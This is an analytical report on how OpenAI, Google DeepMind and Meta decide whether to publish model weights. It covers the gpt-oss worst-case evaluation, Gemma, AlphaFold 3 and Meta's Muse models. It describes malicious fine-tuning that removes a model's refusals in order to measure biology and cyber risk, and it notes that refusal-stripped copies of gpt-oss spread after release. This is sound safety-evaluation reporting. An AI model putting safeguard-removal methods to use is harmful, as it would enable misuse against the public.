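The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model reaches the High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI set out two questions about the larger model. The first, about absolute danger, was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, was whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

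Other developers had mostly tested how often a new open model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this measures only the released version, which attackers can change. Their alternative, malicious fine-tuning, imitates an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

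The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they taught the model to search the web more effectively and gave it specialist questions, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in the framework, because gpt-oss was far from High there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI kept the altered weights private.

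The main comparisons were with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had judged below High in both fields, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above | About level with all three |
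| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Clearly ahead of all three |

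The fine-tuned model therefore showed broad knowledge of biology but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. It scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four further tests and found the two models about equal on average.

Training gpt-oss for cybersecurity achieved little. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up early. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned version came within three percentage points of o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving three-quarters of those challenges would take 367 attempts at each. That might be acceptable to someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably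 deter an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live system. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after this training. On the second question, SecureBio had found the fine-tuned model three to five points ahead of R1-0528, the strongest open model available when it ran its tests. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through OpenAI's assessment, and after adding them to the comparison, OpenAI found that no open model was consistently ahead of the others. The release of these two models, both from Chinese companies, made gpt-oss safer to publish by this measure, even though its own capabilities had not changed.

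### From an objection to a rule

The usual safety objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them and anyone can strip out the safeguards. This is true of every model, so it doesn't help identify the dangerous ones. OpenAI assumes the safeguards are gone and tests how much harm a determined attacker could then do. If the result is below its High threshold and similar open models already exist, OpenAI can no longer cite the general objection as a reason to withhold the weights. A High result gives it a specific reason that outsiders can examine. This approach goes further than the one OpenAI took with GPT-2.

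The rule leaves OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI wrote that the findings "informed" its decision, and Wallace and colleagues described the final judgement as holistic, based also on threat models and available safeguards. They did not say how large an advance over existing open models would count as significant. They conceded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and found a similar gap in the first part of the rule. It asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding that a model is High, including which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Of the four biology tests that OpenAI was using at the time, o3 already exceeded the expert scores on all but ProtocolQA. Outsiders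 can't tell whether a model that also beat the experts on ProtocolQA would automatically count as High, so OpenAI could change the threshold if a later model came close to it.

METR was otherwise fairly satisfied. It classed five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, on the criteria, as partly addressed. But its review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though it says its conclusions did not change.

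METR also noted that the test left out the possibility that a biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they might also have underestimated the danger because their training data was limited, they gave the model only simple tools, and an attacker might gain something by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. But they had not fine-tuned the Chinese models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was.

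In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel wrote that OpenAI's approach "may seem sensible" but relied on a moving target and an internal framework, with no external oversight. The moving target is a problem for judging marginal risk, as the release of Qwen and Kimi during the tests showed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged the related problem that small steps can add up to a dangerous model. The High threshold is meant to prevent this, since it does not rise when competitors publish stronger models. But it only works if OpenAI keeps it fixed, which outsiders can't check while the criteria are private.

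Petropoulos and colleagues also reported that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed had appeared since its release. OpenAI's test had already assumed that people would remove the refusals, and these versions show that the assumption was realistic. They noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, so OpenAI's caution did little to limit what attackers could download.

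### The same rule applied to closed models

A developer with a test for which weights are safe to publish could also apply it to the models it keeps private. For some of OpenAI's models, the result is obvious. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology, so its weights would fail the test even without fine-tuning.

Withholding the less capable closed models is harder to explain on safety grounds. OpenAI kept o3's weights private even though it had judged the model to be below its High capability threshold. It could reasonably have argued that o3 was better than the open models of 2025 and that releasing it would have advanced open models' capabilities, or that malicious fine-tuning might raise o3 to High. In the gpt-oss paper, Wallace and colleagues tested o3 in biology without its refusals but did not train it further for harm, so they did not rule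 out the second possibility.

OpenAI ran at least part of the test on o4-mini, since METR received preliminary results and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned version of that model. The only version of o4-mini in the published paper is one trained not to refuse requests. Wallace and colleagues compared it with gpt-oss to see whether filtering biology texts had weakened gpt-oss. The filtering had made little difference, and the two models performed about equally in biology and on general benchmarks. The researchers did not consider whether o4-mini's weights would be safe to publish.

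If gpt-oss-120b was safe enough to release and o4-mini was about as capable, as their comparison suggests, fear of biological misuse can't be the main reason OpenAI kept o4-mini closed. Patel's observation suggests that protecting trade secrets is a likelier reason, since OpenAI had designed gpt-oss to reveal none and o4-mini may well contain some. OpenAI was also still charging for o4-mini. Safety testing determined which models OpenAI could publish, but commercial considerations probably played a large part in its choice among them.

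### OpenAI's position in 2026

By July 2026 Chinese developers had come much closer to the frontier. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported that Kimi K3, the open-weight model Moonshot released that month, ranked fourth on one index of general ability, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. American officials were considering restrictions on such models, and reporters asked OpenAI for its position.

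An OpenAI spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, "Advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness." The spokesperson said the advances showed the need for a national framework for the United States to evaluate new models quickly, manage the risks and get powerful tools to people defending computer systems. OpenAI described open source as part of "democratizing access" within that framework but did not explain how the framework would work. It could mean a public version of the gpt-oss test, or a licensing system that small developers could not afford. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned of the second outcome, arguing that closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

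OpenAI's choice of legislation hints at how much outside scrutiny it wanted. The same week, it endorsed a Massachusetts bill on frontier AI safety. Anthropic had backed a stricter version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, which the bill OpenAI endorsed did not.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was much more critical of open weights. Before joining the company, he had worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called open models a strategic advantage for the United States. In July he wrote on X that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball accepted that open models spread existing AI at least about as fast as closed ones do, but he worried about the next generation. He argued that if a free model soon matches every new frontier model,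 the developer can't earn back what it spent, and investors will stop paying for larger training runs. "In the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex [capital spending]," he wrote. He also thought that a world dominated by open models might end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service, according to BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*.

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the "decelerationist" remark "a stupid thing to say". Ball's main point is sound, because a developer that can't charge for its work will find it harder to raise money. But strong competition can push a leading company to invest more to stay ahead, and Moonshot trained a very large model while planning to give away its weights. Ball's conclusion also depends on how quickly open models catch up. A one-year lag might give a developer time to recover its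 training costs, but a two-month lag would not.

Ball's argument restates the commercial reason for withholding weights as a public benefit. OpenAI had said in 2020 that selling access to GPT-3 paid for its research, and Ball extended this from one company's budget to the progress of the whole field. He was posting under his own name, and OpenAI's official position was friendlier to open models. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that the company was a late signatory to the July open letter defending such models. Someone could hold both positions by favouring open models that stay well behind the frontier and opposing ones that catch up with it. That would also fit OpenAI's release of gpt-oss at a time when it had better models to sell.

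OpenAI seems not to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss by December 2026. It listed nine releases between 9 July and 4 November, including several versions of GPT-6, and described none as open-weight. In late August, it was still using the year-old gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate its new chip's speed in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

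Misuse had become a much stronger reason to withhold the weights of OpenAI's best models since 2024, when the company told the US government that even its most capable models were not especially risky. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A year earlier, o3 had failed every simulated network attack it attempted without help.

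OpenAI's safeguards for Astra mostly depend on the company hosting the model. Wu (2026) reported in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring for cyber misuse and further restricted access to some advanced hacking abilities. Anyone who had the weights could avoid both measures. OpenAI first offered the model to business customers in its trusted-access programme and planned to extend it within days to API users and paying ChatGPT subscribers. As with GPT-3, the announced rollout does not include releasing the weights.

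OpenAI now justifies keeping its strongest models closed mainly by citing the risk of misuse, a concern that became specific with the gpt-oss test and urgent because of Astra's abilities. Lehane's other reason, protecting America's strategic advantage, still appears in the company's warnings about distillation, although keeping weights private offers only limited protection against that. The commercial reason also remains, but in 2026 Ball argued it most openly, presenting it as a concern for the pace of AI progress.

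## Google DeepMind's open Gemma and closed Gemini

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has published open-weight language models regularly since February 2024, whereas OpenAI went almost six years between such releases. These models, called Gemma, are built with the same technology as Gemini, Google's flagship family, whose weights it keeps private. In two interviews in 2024, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs the laboratory, said that openness is nearly always good, that technology with dangerous uses is an exception, and that open models might have to stay about a year behind the frontier. Google's releases have roughly matched this description, but the company appears never to have committed to a one-year delay.

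### Two families of models

Google has released four generations of Gemma, in February 2024, June 2024, March 2025 and April 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Gemma (language model)*. All of them are small, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page calls them "lightweight". The largest Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters, while several Chinese open-weight models have more than 700 billion. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) puts the compressed weights of the 31-billion-parameter model at about 19 gigabytes, which fit on one high-end graphics card. The smallest versions run on a phone without an internet connection.

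Google published earlier generations of Gemma under its own terms of use. For Gemma 4 it switched to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone alter the model and sell products built on it. In its *Gemma 4* announcement, Google credited developers' feedback for the change, which Clément Delangue of Hugging Face called "a huge milestone" (The Next Web, 2026).

Gemma also helps Google's other businesses. Google developed the phone versions with its Pixel team and the chipmakers Qualcomm and MediaTek, and it encouraged Android developers to build on them in preparation for Gemini Nano 4, a model for phones. Google would struggle to keep such a model's weights secret in any case, since it has to store them on the customer's device. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced that people had downloaded Gemma models more than a billion times by August 2026.

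The Gemma team wrote that it still believed openness could spread the benefits of AI, but that Google had to keep weighing this against the risk of malicious use. It also promised to keep "monitoring downstream model usage". Google can monitor only some of this usage, by examining the altered versions people post on download sites and following public reports of abuse. It receives no data from a phone running Gemma offline.

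### Hassabis's argument in 2024

In *Demis Hassabis*, a podcast interview from early 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked how Google would stop foreign agents from stealing its models' weights. Hassabis described Google's computer security and then brought up open source himself. He called his laboratory "huge proponents of open source and open science" and named some of the work it had given away, most recently GraphCast, a weather-prediction system. For general-purpose models, though, he wanted people who favour open-sourcing everything to explain how to stop criminals or rogue states from using the same systems for harm. He said he didn't know the answer and hadn't heard a convincing one.

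Hassabis developed the argument that August in a conversation with Hannah Fry (2024), *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*. He made an exception to openness for dual-use technology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, and he put advanced AI in that category. He wanted good scientists to have access so that they could make progress, but wanted to keep it from bad actors. He said a company that hosts its model can cut off someone who misuses it, whereas an open release is "a one-way door". He thought open models were fine for the time being but expected them to become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems could act more independently. He suggested that developers should perhaps open-source only models that lag about a year behind the frontier. He thought Google DeepMind would probably do this and was more or less doing so already with Gemma.

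The one-year lag is a form of staged access in which the last stage, open models of similar ability, has a set date. For a year, the developer hosts the strongest model and watches how people use it, and defenders have time to prepare. By the time the open models appear, people already know roughly what they can do. OpenAI's plan for GPT-3 did not include a final stage of open models.

A year's delay doesn't make a model safe, though. The developer should presumably keep the weights private for longer than a year if the hosted model proves good at helping people make pathogens, but has little safety reason to wait that long if it proves harmless. Because the lag is measured relative to the frontier, a model that trails by a year in 2028 may also be far more dangerous than the best model of 2024. OpenAI's fixed High threshold avoids this problem, at least in theory.

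Hassabis's argument also doesn't explain why Google kept Gemini closed in 2024. He told Patel that existing systems were not dangerous, and he told Fry that openness was still fine. Google may have wanted to establish the practice before systems became dangerous, which would be reasonable. But wanting to charge for its best models would explain the decision just as well. OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-4 closed raised the same difficulty.

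### How far Gemma trails

Google released Gemini 3 Pro at the end of 2025 and Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026. The two share some technology and research, according to Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models*, so Google took only a few months to bring that work to an open model. By November it had moved on to Gemini 4, but its official documentation, Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* (2026), still featured Gemma 4. Because Google had updated Gemini but not Gemma, its newest general-purpose open model was by then using research from a flagship about a year old.

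Google continued to add specialised open models. In the first days of December 2026, Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). The same week, *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced Google's most advanced open model for health care.

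Sharing research with Gemini doesn't make Gemma equally capable, and comparing their abilities requires test scores. In the technical report, the Gemma team compared Gemma 4 with Gemma 3 and with other companies' models but gave no scores for Gemini, so readers can't use the report to check whether Google's open models trail its closed ones by a year. The scores do show how much Gemma improved in the 13 months between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

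| Test | Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4% | 84.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 20.8% | 89.2% |
| Hard tasks at a computer's command line (Terminal Bench Hard) | 4% | 36% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests | 10 | 39 |
| Arena rating from people comparing anonymous answers, June 2026 | 1366 (157th place) | 1451 (43rd place) |

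The index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) and the others from the technical report. Gemma 4 can reason at length before it answers, which Gemma 3 could not, and this probably accounts for much of the improvement.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Arena with a rating of 1508, 57 points above Gemma. By the usual formula, that gap means people would prefer Fable's answer about 58% of the time. Gemma was therefore close to the frontier on Arena, but people's preferences between chat answers reveal little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. Artificial Analysis found that Gemma 4 scored slightly below a similar-sized Chinese model, Qwen3.5 27B, mainly because it was weaker at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task of many steps by itself. Hassabis had expected agentic abilities to make open models dangerous.

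Seven open-weight entries, all from Chinese developers, ranked above Gemma 4 on Arena. Google's open model thus added little, at least in general ability, to what an attacker could already download. This also makes it hard to argue that Google has to keep Gemma so small for safety, since it could presumably publish a somewhat larger and stronger model without overtaking the open models already available.

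Google is rumoured to have considered doing so. On the day of the release, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, seemed to mention a Gemma 4 with 124 billion parameters in a post, then removed the reference, according to the Reddit user cgs019283 in *Will Gemma 4 124B MoE open as well?*. The user guessed that this model had beaten Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper closed models. Google has not published a Gemma of that size, but there could be many reasons for that, and there is no other evidence for the guess. If it were right, Google would be basing the gap between its open and closed models mostly on what it sells rather than on the safety argument.

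The lag idea also doesn't by itself explain why Google builds separate open models. Google could achieve a one-year lag by publishing each Gemini model's weights a year after launch. Making a small model instead lets Google choose what to reveal, much as OpenAI did when it designed gpt-oss from publicly known components.

### AlphaFold 3

Hassabis's distinction between scientific tools and general-purpose models suggests that Google would share the scientific tools freely. It had open-sourced an earlier version of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AI to discover drugs and that Hassabis also heads.

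Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in Nature on 8 May 2024 without releasing its code or weights. Scientists could use most of its capabilities for free through a website, AlphaFold Server, but only for non-commercial work.

Google DeepMind published its safety reasoning the same day. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) described an internal risk assessment and consultations with more than 50 experts, in fields from virology to national security, over the life of AlphaFold. They compared the model with what was already available, including a public database of about 200,000 molecular structures, some of them from viruses. They noted that AlphaFold predicts the structure of molecules and does not design new ones, and said they knew of no credible report of anyone trying to use an AI biology model to cause harm. They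 concluded that AlphaFold 3 "can be safely released" and did not materially raise the risk compared with similar tools.

This argument from marginal risk favours release, but it doesn't quite settle whether the weights were safe to publish, because that day's release was a hosted website. A website lets Google screen what users ask for, and Griffin and colleagues announced a small trial of such screening. But they presented the trial as preparation for more powerful future biology models and did not claim that AlphaFold 3 needed it. According to Fortune (2024), John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, also discussed the expert consultations with reporters at the launch and said that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risks.

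Google DeepMind gave a commercial reason for restricting AlphaFold 3. Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president of research, told Nature that the company had to balance scientists' access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology quoted this remark in an article calling for AlphaFold 3 to be open source. Nature normally expects authors to make their code available, but it cited biosecurity among the possible grounds for an exception, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN. In such cases, the journal said, it works with authors on substitutes such as pseudocode, an outline of a program that a computer can't run. Nature therefore defended the missing code partly on safety grounds, while Google DeepMind was describing the risk as small.

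Scientists protested at once in a letter to Nature, writing that they were "disappointed with the lack of code, or even executables" (programs they could run). Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes the letter, which Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, co-wrote. The scientists objected that Nature had published a result without giving other researchers the means to test it. More than 650 people endorsed the letter. Within about a week of publication, after the first 500 had signed, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic announced that they were working on releasing the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

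Google DeepMind kept to that timetable. In November 2024 it published the code for anyone to download and use non-commercially, but it gave the weights only to scientists with an academic affiliation who asked for them. In an excerpt reproduced by Human Progress, Nature wrote that the company had "swiftly reversed course".

Nothing about the biological risk is known to have changed in that week of May, so the protest is the most likely cause of the reversal. The November terms also fit the commercial reason best, because Isomorphic's competitors are drug companies and a rule against commercial use excludes all of them. Requiring an academic affiliation has some safety value because it keeps the weights from people who might casually misuse them, but a scientist at a drug company is no more likely to build a weapon than one at a university.

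Google DeepMind publicly disclosed its commercial interest from the start, although it could have justified its decision on biosecurity grounds with the backing of a leading journal. It also found a compromise that served most of the critics without giving the model to Isomorphic's rivals. A similar compromise would be harder for Gemini because almost anyone could be a customer.

### Limits on publishing research

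A research paper can help a competitor even without weights. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it for anyone to use. OpenAI and other companies built their products on it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and was holding back some strategically important work on generative AI for six months. Hassabis has complained that rivals use open research without contributing any of their own. His complaint is about fairness and competition, so it would apply even if nobody misused AI. As with GPT-4, it applies even more strongly to the weights than to papers.

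The restrictions still allow a good deal of publication. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes the models' architecture in detail and gives the number of chips used to train each one, up to 12,288. OpenAI had withheld this kind of information about GPT-4. Google seems willing to explain how it makes its small models, which it already releases for free.

### The 2026 standards body

By July 2026 Hassabis sounded more alarmed, describing AI-driven cyber risks as "warning shots" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He said that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have the same cyber abilities, along with far more serious biological and nuclear ones. This timeline fits what he told Fry in August 2024, that the danger was two to four years away. He also stressed that more powerful closed models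 from the major laboratories would bring their own risks.

Hassabis's warning shows that a one-year lag would achieve little. Closed models already had some of the hacking abilities that worried him, so open models exactly a year behind would have them by the middle of 2027, well within the 18 months in his warning. A lag gives defenders valuable time to repair their systems, but it can't keep a dangerous ability out of open models permanently.

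In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published that month, Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body for the most capable models, but he didn't mention a lag. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open source.

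The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models for up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the dangers became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026.

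The rules could apply to frontier models from any country, "whether they are open or closed", and would exempt everything below the frontier. Hassabis was therefore not asking for a ban on open frontier models, and Google also belatedly signed the July open letter defending open weights. Gemini would have to take the tests, but Google's open models would probably be exempt as long as Google kept them well below the frontier.

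Peter Wildeford, a commentator on AI policy, considered FINRA a poor model because an industry body is more prone to regulatory capture. Independent board members might reduce that risk, and the exemption would spare universities and most start-ups. Developers that publish frontier weights, who in 2026 were mainly Chinese, would have the most to lose. An American rule could stop companies in the United States from deploying a model that failed, but not a foreign developer from posting the weights or people elsewhere from downloading them.

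The one-year lag also weakens the proposal. Hassabis wants the body to update its benchmarks regularly so that they keep pace with AI. If the threshold for a frontier model rises each time, a model that would have needed testing in 2026 might be exempt in 2028, although it could do just as much harm. An absolute limit on particular abilities would prevent this, but the essay doesn't include one.

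Treating open and closed models alike would also affect them differently. Hassabis expects developers to work with the standards body on serious flaws that come to light after release, which is much easier for a developer that hosts its model. An open release is the one-way door he described to Fry, which suggests that open models need a stricter test beforehand. Hassabis doesn't say whether the body would test them with their refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If it didn't, an open model could pass simply because it refused dangerous requests.

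## Meta's move from open flagship models to closed ones

Meta used to release the weights of its best models. On 23 July 2024 it published those of Llama 3.1 405B, then its most capable language model. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, defended the decision in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. In April 2026 Meta launched a new flagship model and kept the weights private. By October it had adopted much the same policy as Google, which, like OpenAI, keeps its best models closed and releases the weights of weaker ones.

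### The 2024 letter and its exceptions

Zuckerberg predicted in the letter that open models would be safer than closed ones, partly because outsiders could examine them. In a passage reprinted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he said he thought deliberate misuse would be manageable as long as everyone had models of a similar generation, because governments and large institutions "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". This argument works best for hacking, where a defender with more computers can search for flaws faster than an attacker. It is weaker for biological weapons, since extra computing power does little to stop a pathogen that someone has already released. Time reported that many AI safety researchers blamed open models for deepfakes and feared more serious harms.

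The rest of the letter was largely about Meta's own interests. Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business, so publishing Llama would not undercut its revenue the way publishing a model would for a company like OpenAI. He didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. He also expected competition to stay so close that open-sourcing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage". These are good commercial reasons for openness, but they depend on Meta's circumstances and would be much weaker if Meta started to sell access itself.

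Zuckerberg never promised to publish everything. He said on a podcast in 2024 that Meta would keep a model private if its capabilities had changed qualitatively and releasing it seemed irresponsible (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Meta had already withheld a speech generator, Voicebox, in 2023 because of the risk of misuse.

Meta set more formal conditions in February 2025 in its *Frontier AI Framework*, which it had promised at an international summit in Seoul. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. It would release a less dangerous but still high-risk model only after safeguards had lowered the risk. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed Meta's concession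 that some models may be too dangerous to release, but criticised it for considering only deliberate misuse. Meta remained enthusiastic about openness, writing in its announcement of the framework, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), that "open sourcing AI is not optional; it is essential."

All of these exceptions were about danger. Meta had not said that it would withhold a flagship model for commercial reasons.

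### From the 2025 letter to Muse Spark

In 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that he expected Llama to become the industry's most advanced family of models the following year. Instead, Llama 4 disappointed many users, and critics alleged that Meta had trained it on the answers to benchmark tests. In June 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer, and began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

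On 30 July Zuckerberg published another letter, "Personal Superintelligence", about Meta's aim of giving everyone AI that surpasses human abilities. He wrote that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*, TechCrunch treated this passage as a sign that Meta was changing its policy.

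Zuckerberg gave investors additional reasons on an earnings call the same day. He said that some of Meta's models were becoming too big for most other people to use, and that Meta was debating whether publishing them would be useful or would mainly help its competitors. He also raised safety, which was the only reason for being careful that he gave in the letter, written for the public. The competitive reason was still available to the public, since anyone can listen to an earnings call.

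Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's new laboratory, on 8 April 2026. It kept the weights private and offered an API only to selected partners, which Fortune (2026) considered more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop: Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* (2026) had reported that Wang intended to keep some of the largest new models proprietary. Axios thought Meta was holding back the models that Meta believed gave it a competitive edge. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models", as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported.

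Meta also released a revised framework and a risk assessment of Muse Spark on launch day. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) summarises the assessment and reports "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". It also reports that the model could not act autonomously in ways that would make it hard to control. The summary doesn't connect these findings to the decision to keep the weights private.

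### Open weights again, but not for the best model

Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and criticised the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Meta had signed the July open letter defending open weights, and Zuckerberg now wrote that, with its new laboratory established, the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon" (quoted in Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). This suggests a reason for the gap in open releases that is unrelated to danger or revenue, which is that the new laboratory hadn't been ready.

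| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | How Meta offered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | Through its AI assistant, with an API for selected partners |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Through a paid API |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Open | As a download under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Not released | Meta would not say whether it planned to publish the weights |
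| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed | Through an API and a subscription coding tool |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open | As a download under Meta's own licence |

Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with its weights published (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta had announced in August that it would open this version, so complaints about Muse Wonder didn't prompt the release. But by then Meta already had two newer models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Constantin (2026) had reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had said nothing about the weights of version 1.3.

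Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) justified the release as giving people the freedom to run advanced models anywhere, "including at home". The model has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta advertised that it would run on two Apple desktop computers. This makes it hard to argue that Meta withholds models because they are too big for other people to use.

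To explain why Muse Wonder was different, Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). "Security" could refer to misuse or to theft. "Performance" is even less clear, and may mean that Meta wants to keep its lead. Kitson paraphrased Bloomberg's report, so the exact wording is weak evidence of what Wang meant.

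### Whether the models crossed a danger threshold

Meta may have closed its flagship models because it was following its own rules. It had said since 2024 that it might withhold a dangerous model, and its new models may be dangerous. The February 2025 framework predates Muse Spark by more than a year, so Meta could have cited it as an earlier commitment. Meta couldn't cite the revised version that way for Muse Spark, because it published the revision on the day of the launch, but the revision does predate Muse Wonder.

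Meta's revised framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, sorts models into moderate or lower, high, and critical risk. For cybersecurity, Meta first tests a model on simple hacking puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds in any of ten attempts. Meta rates the model moderate or lower if it solves fewer than three-quarters of the puzzles in every category. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and runs harder tests. The high rating stands if, for example, the model can break into a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm.

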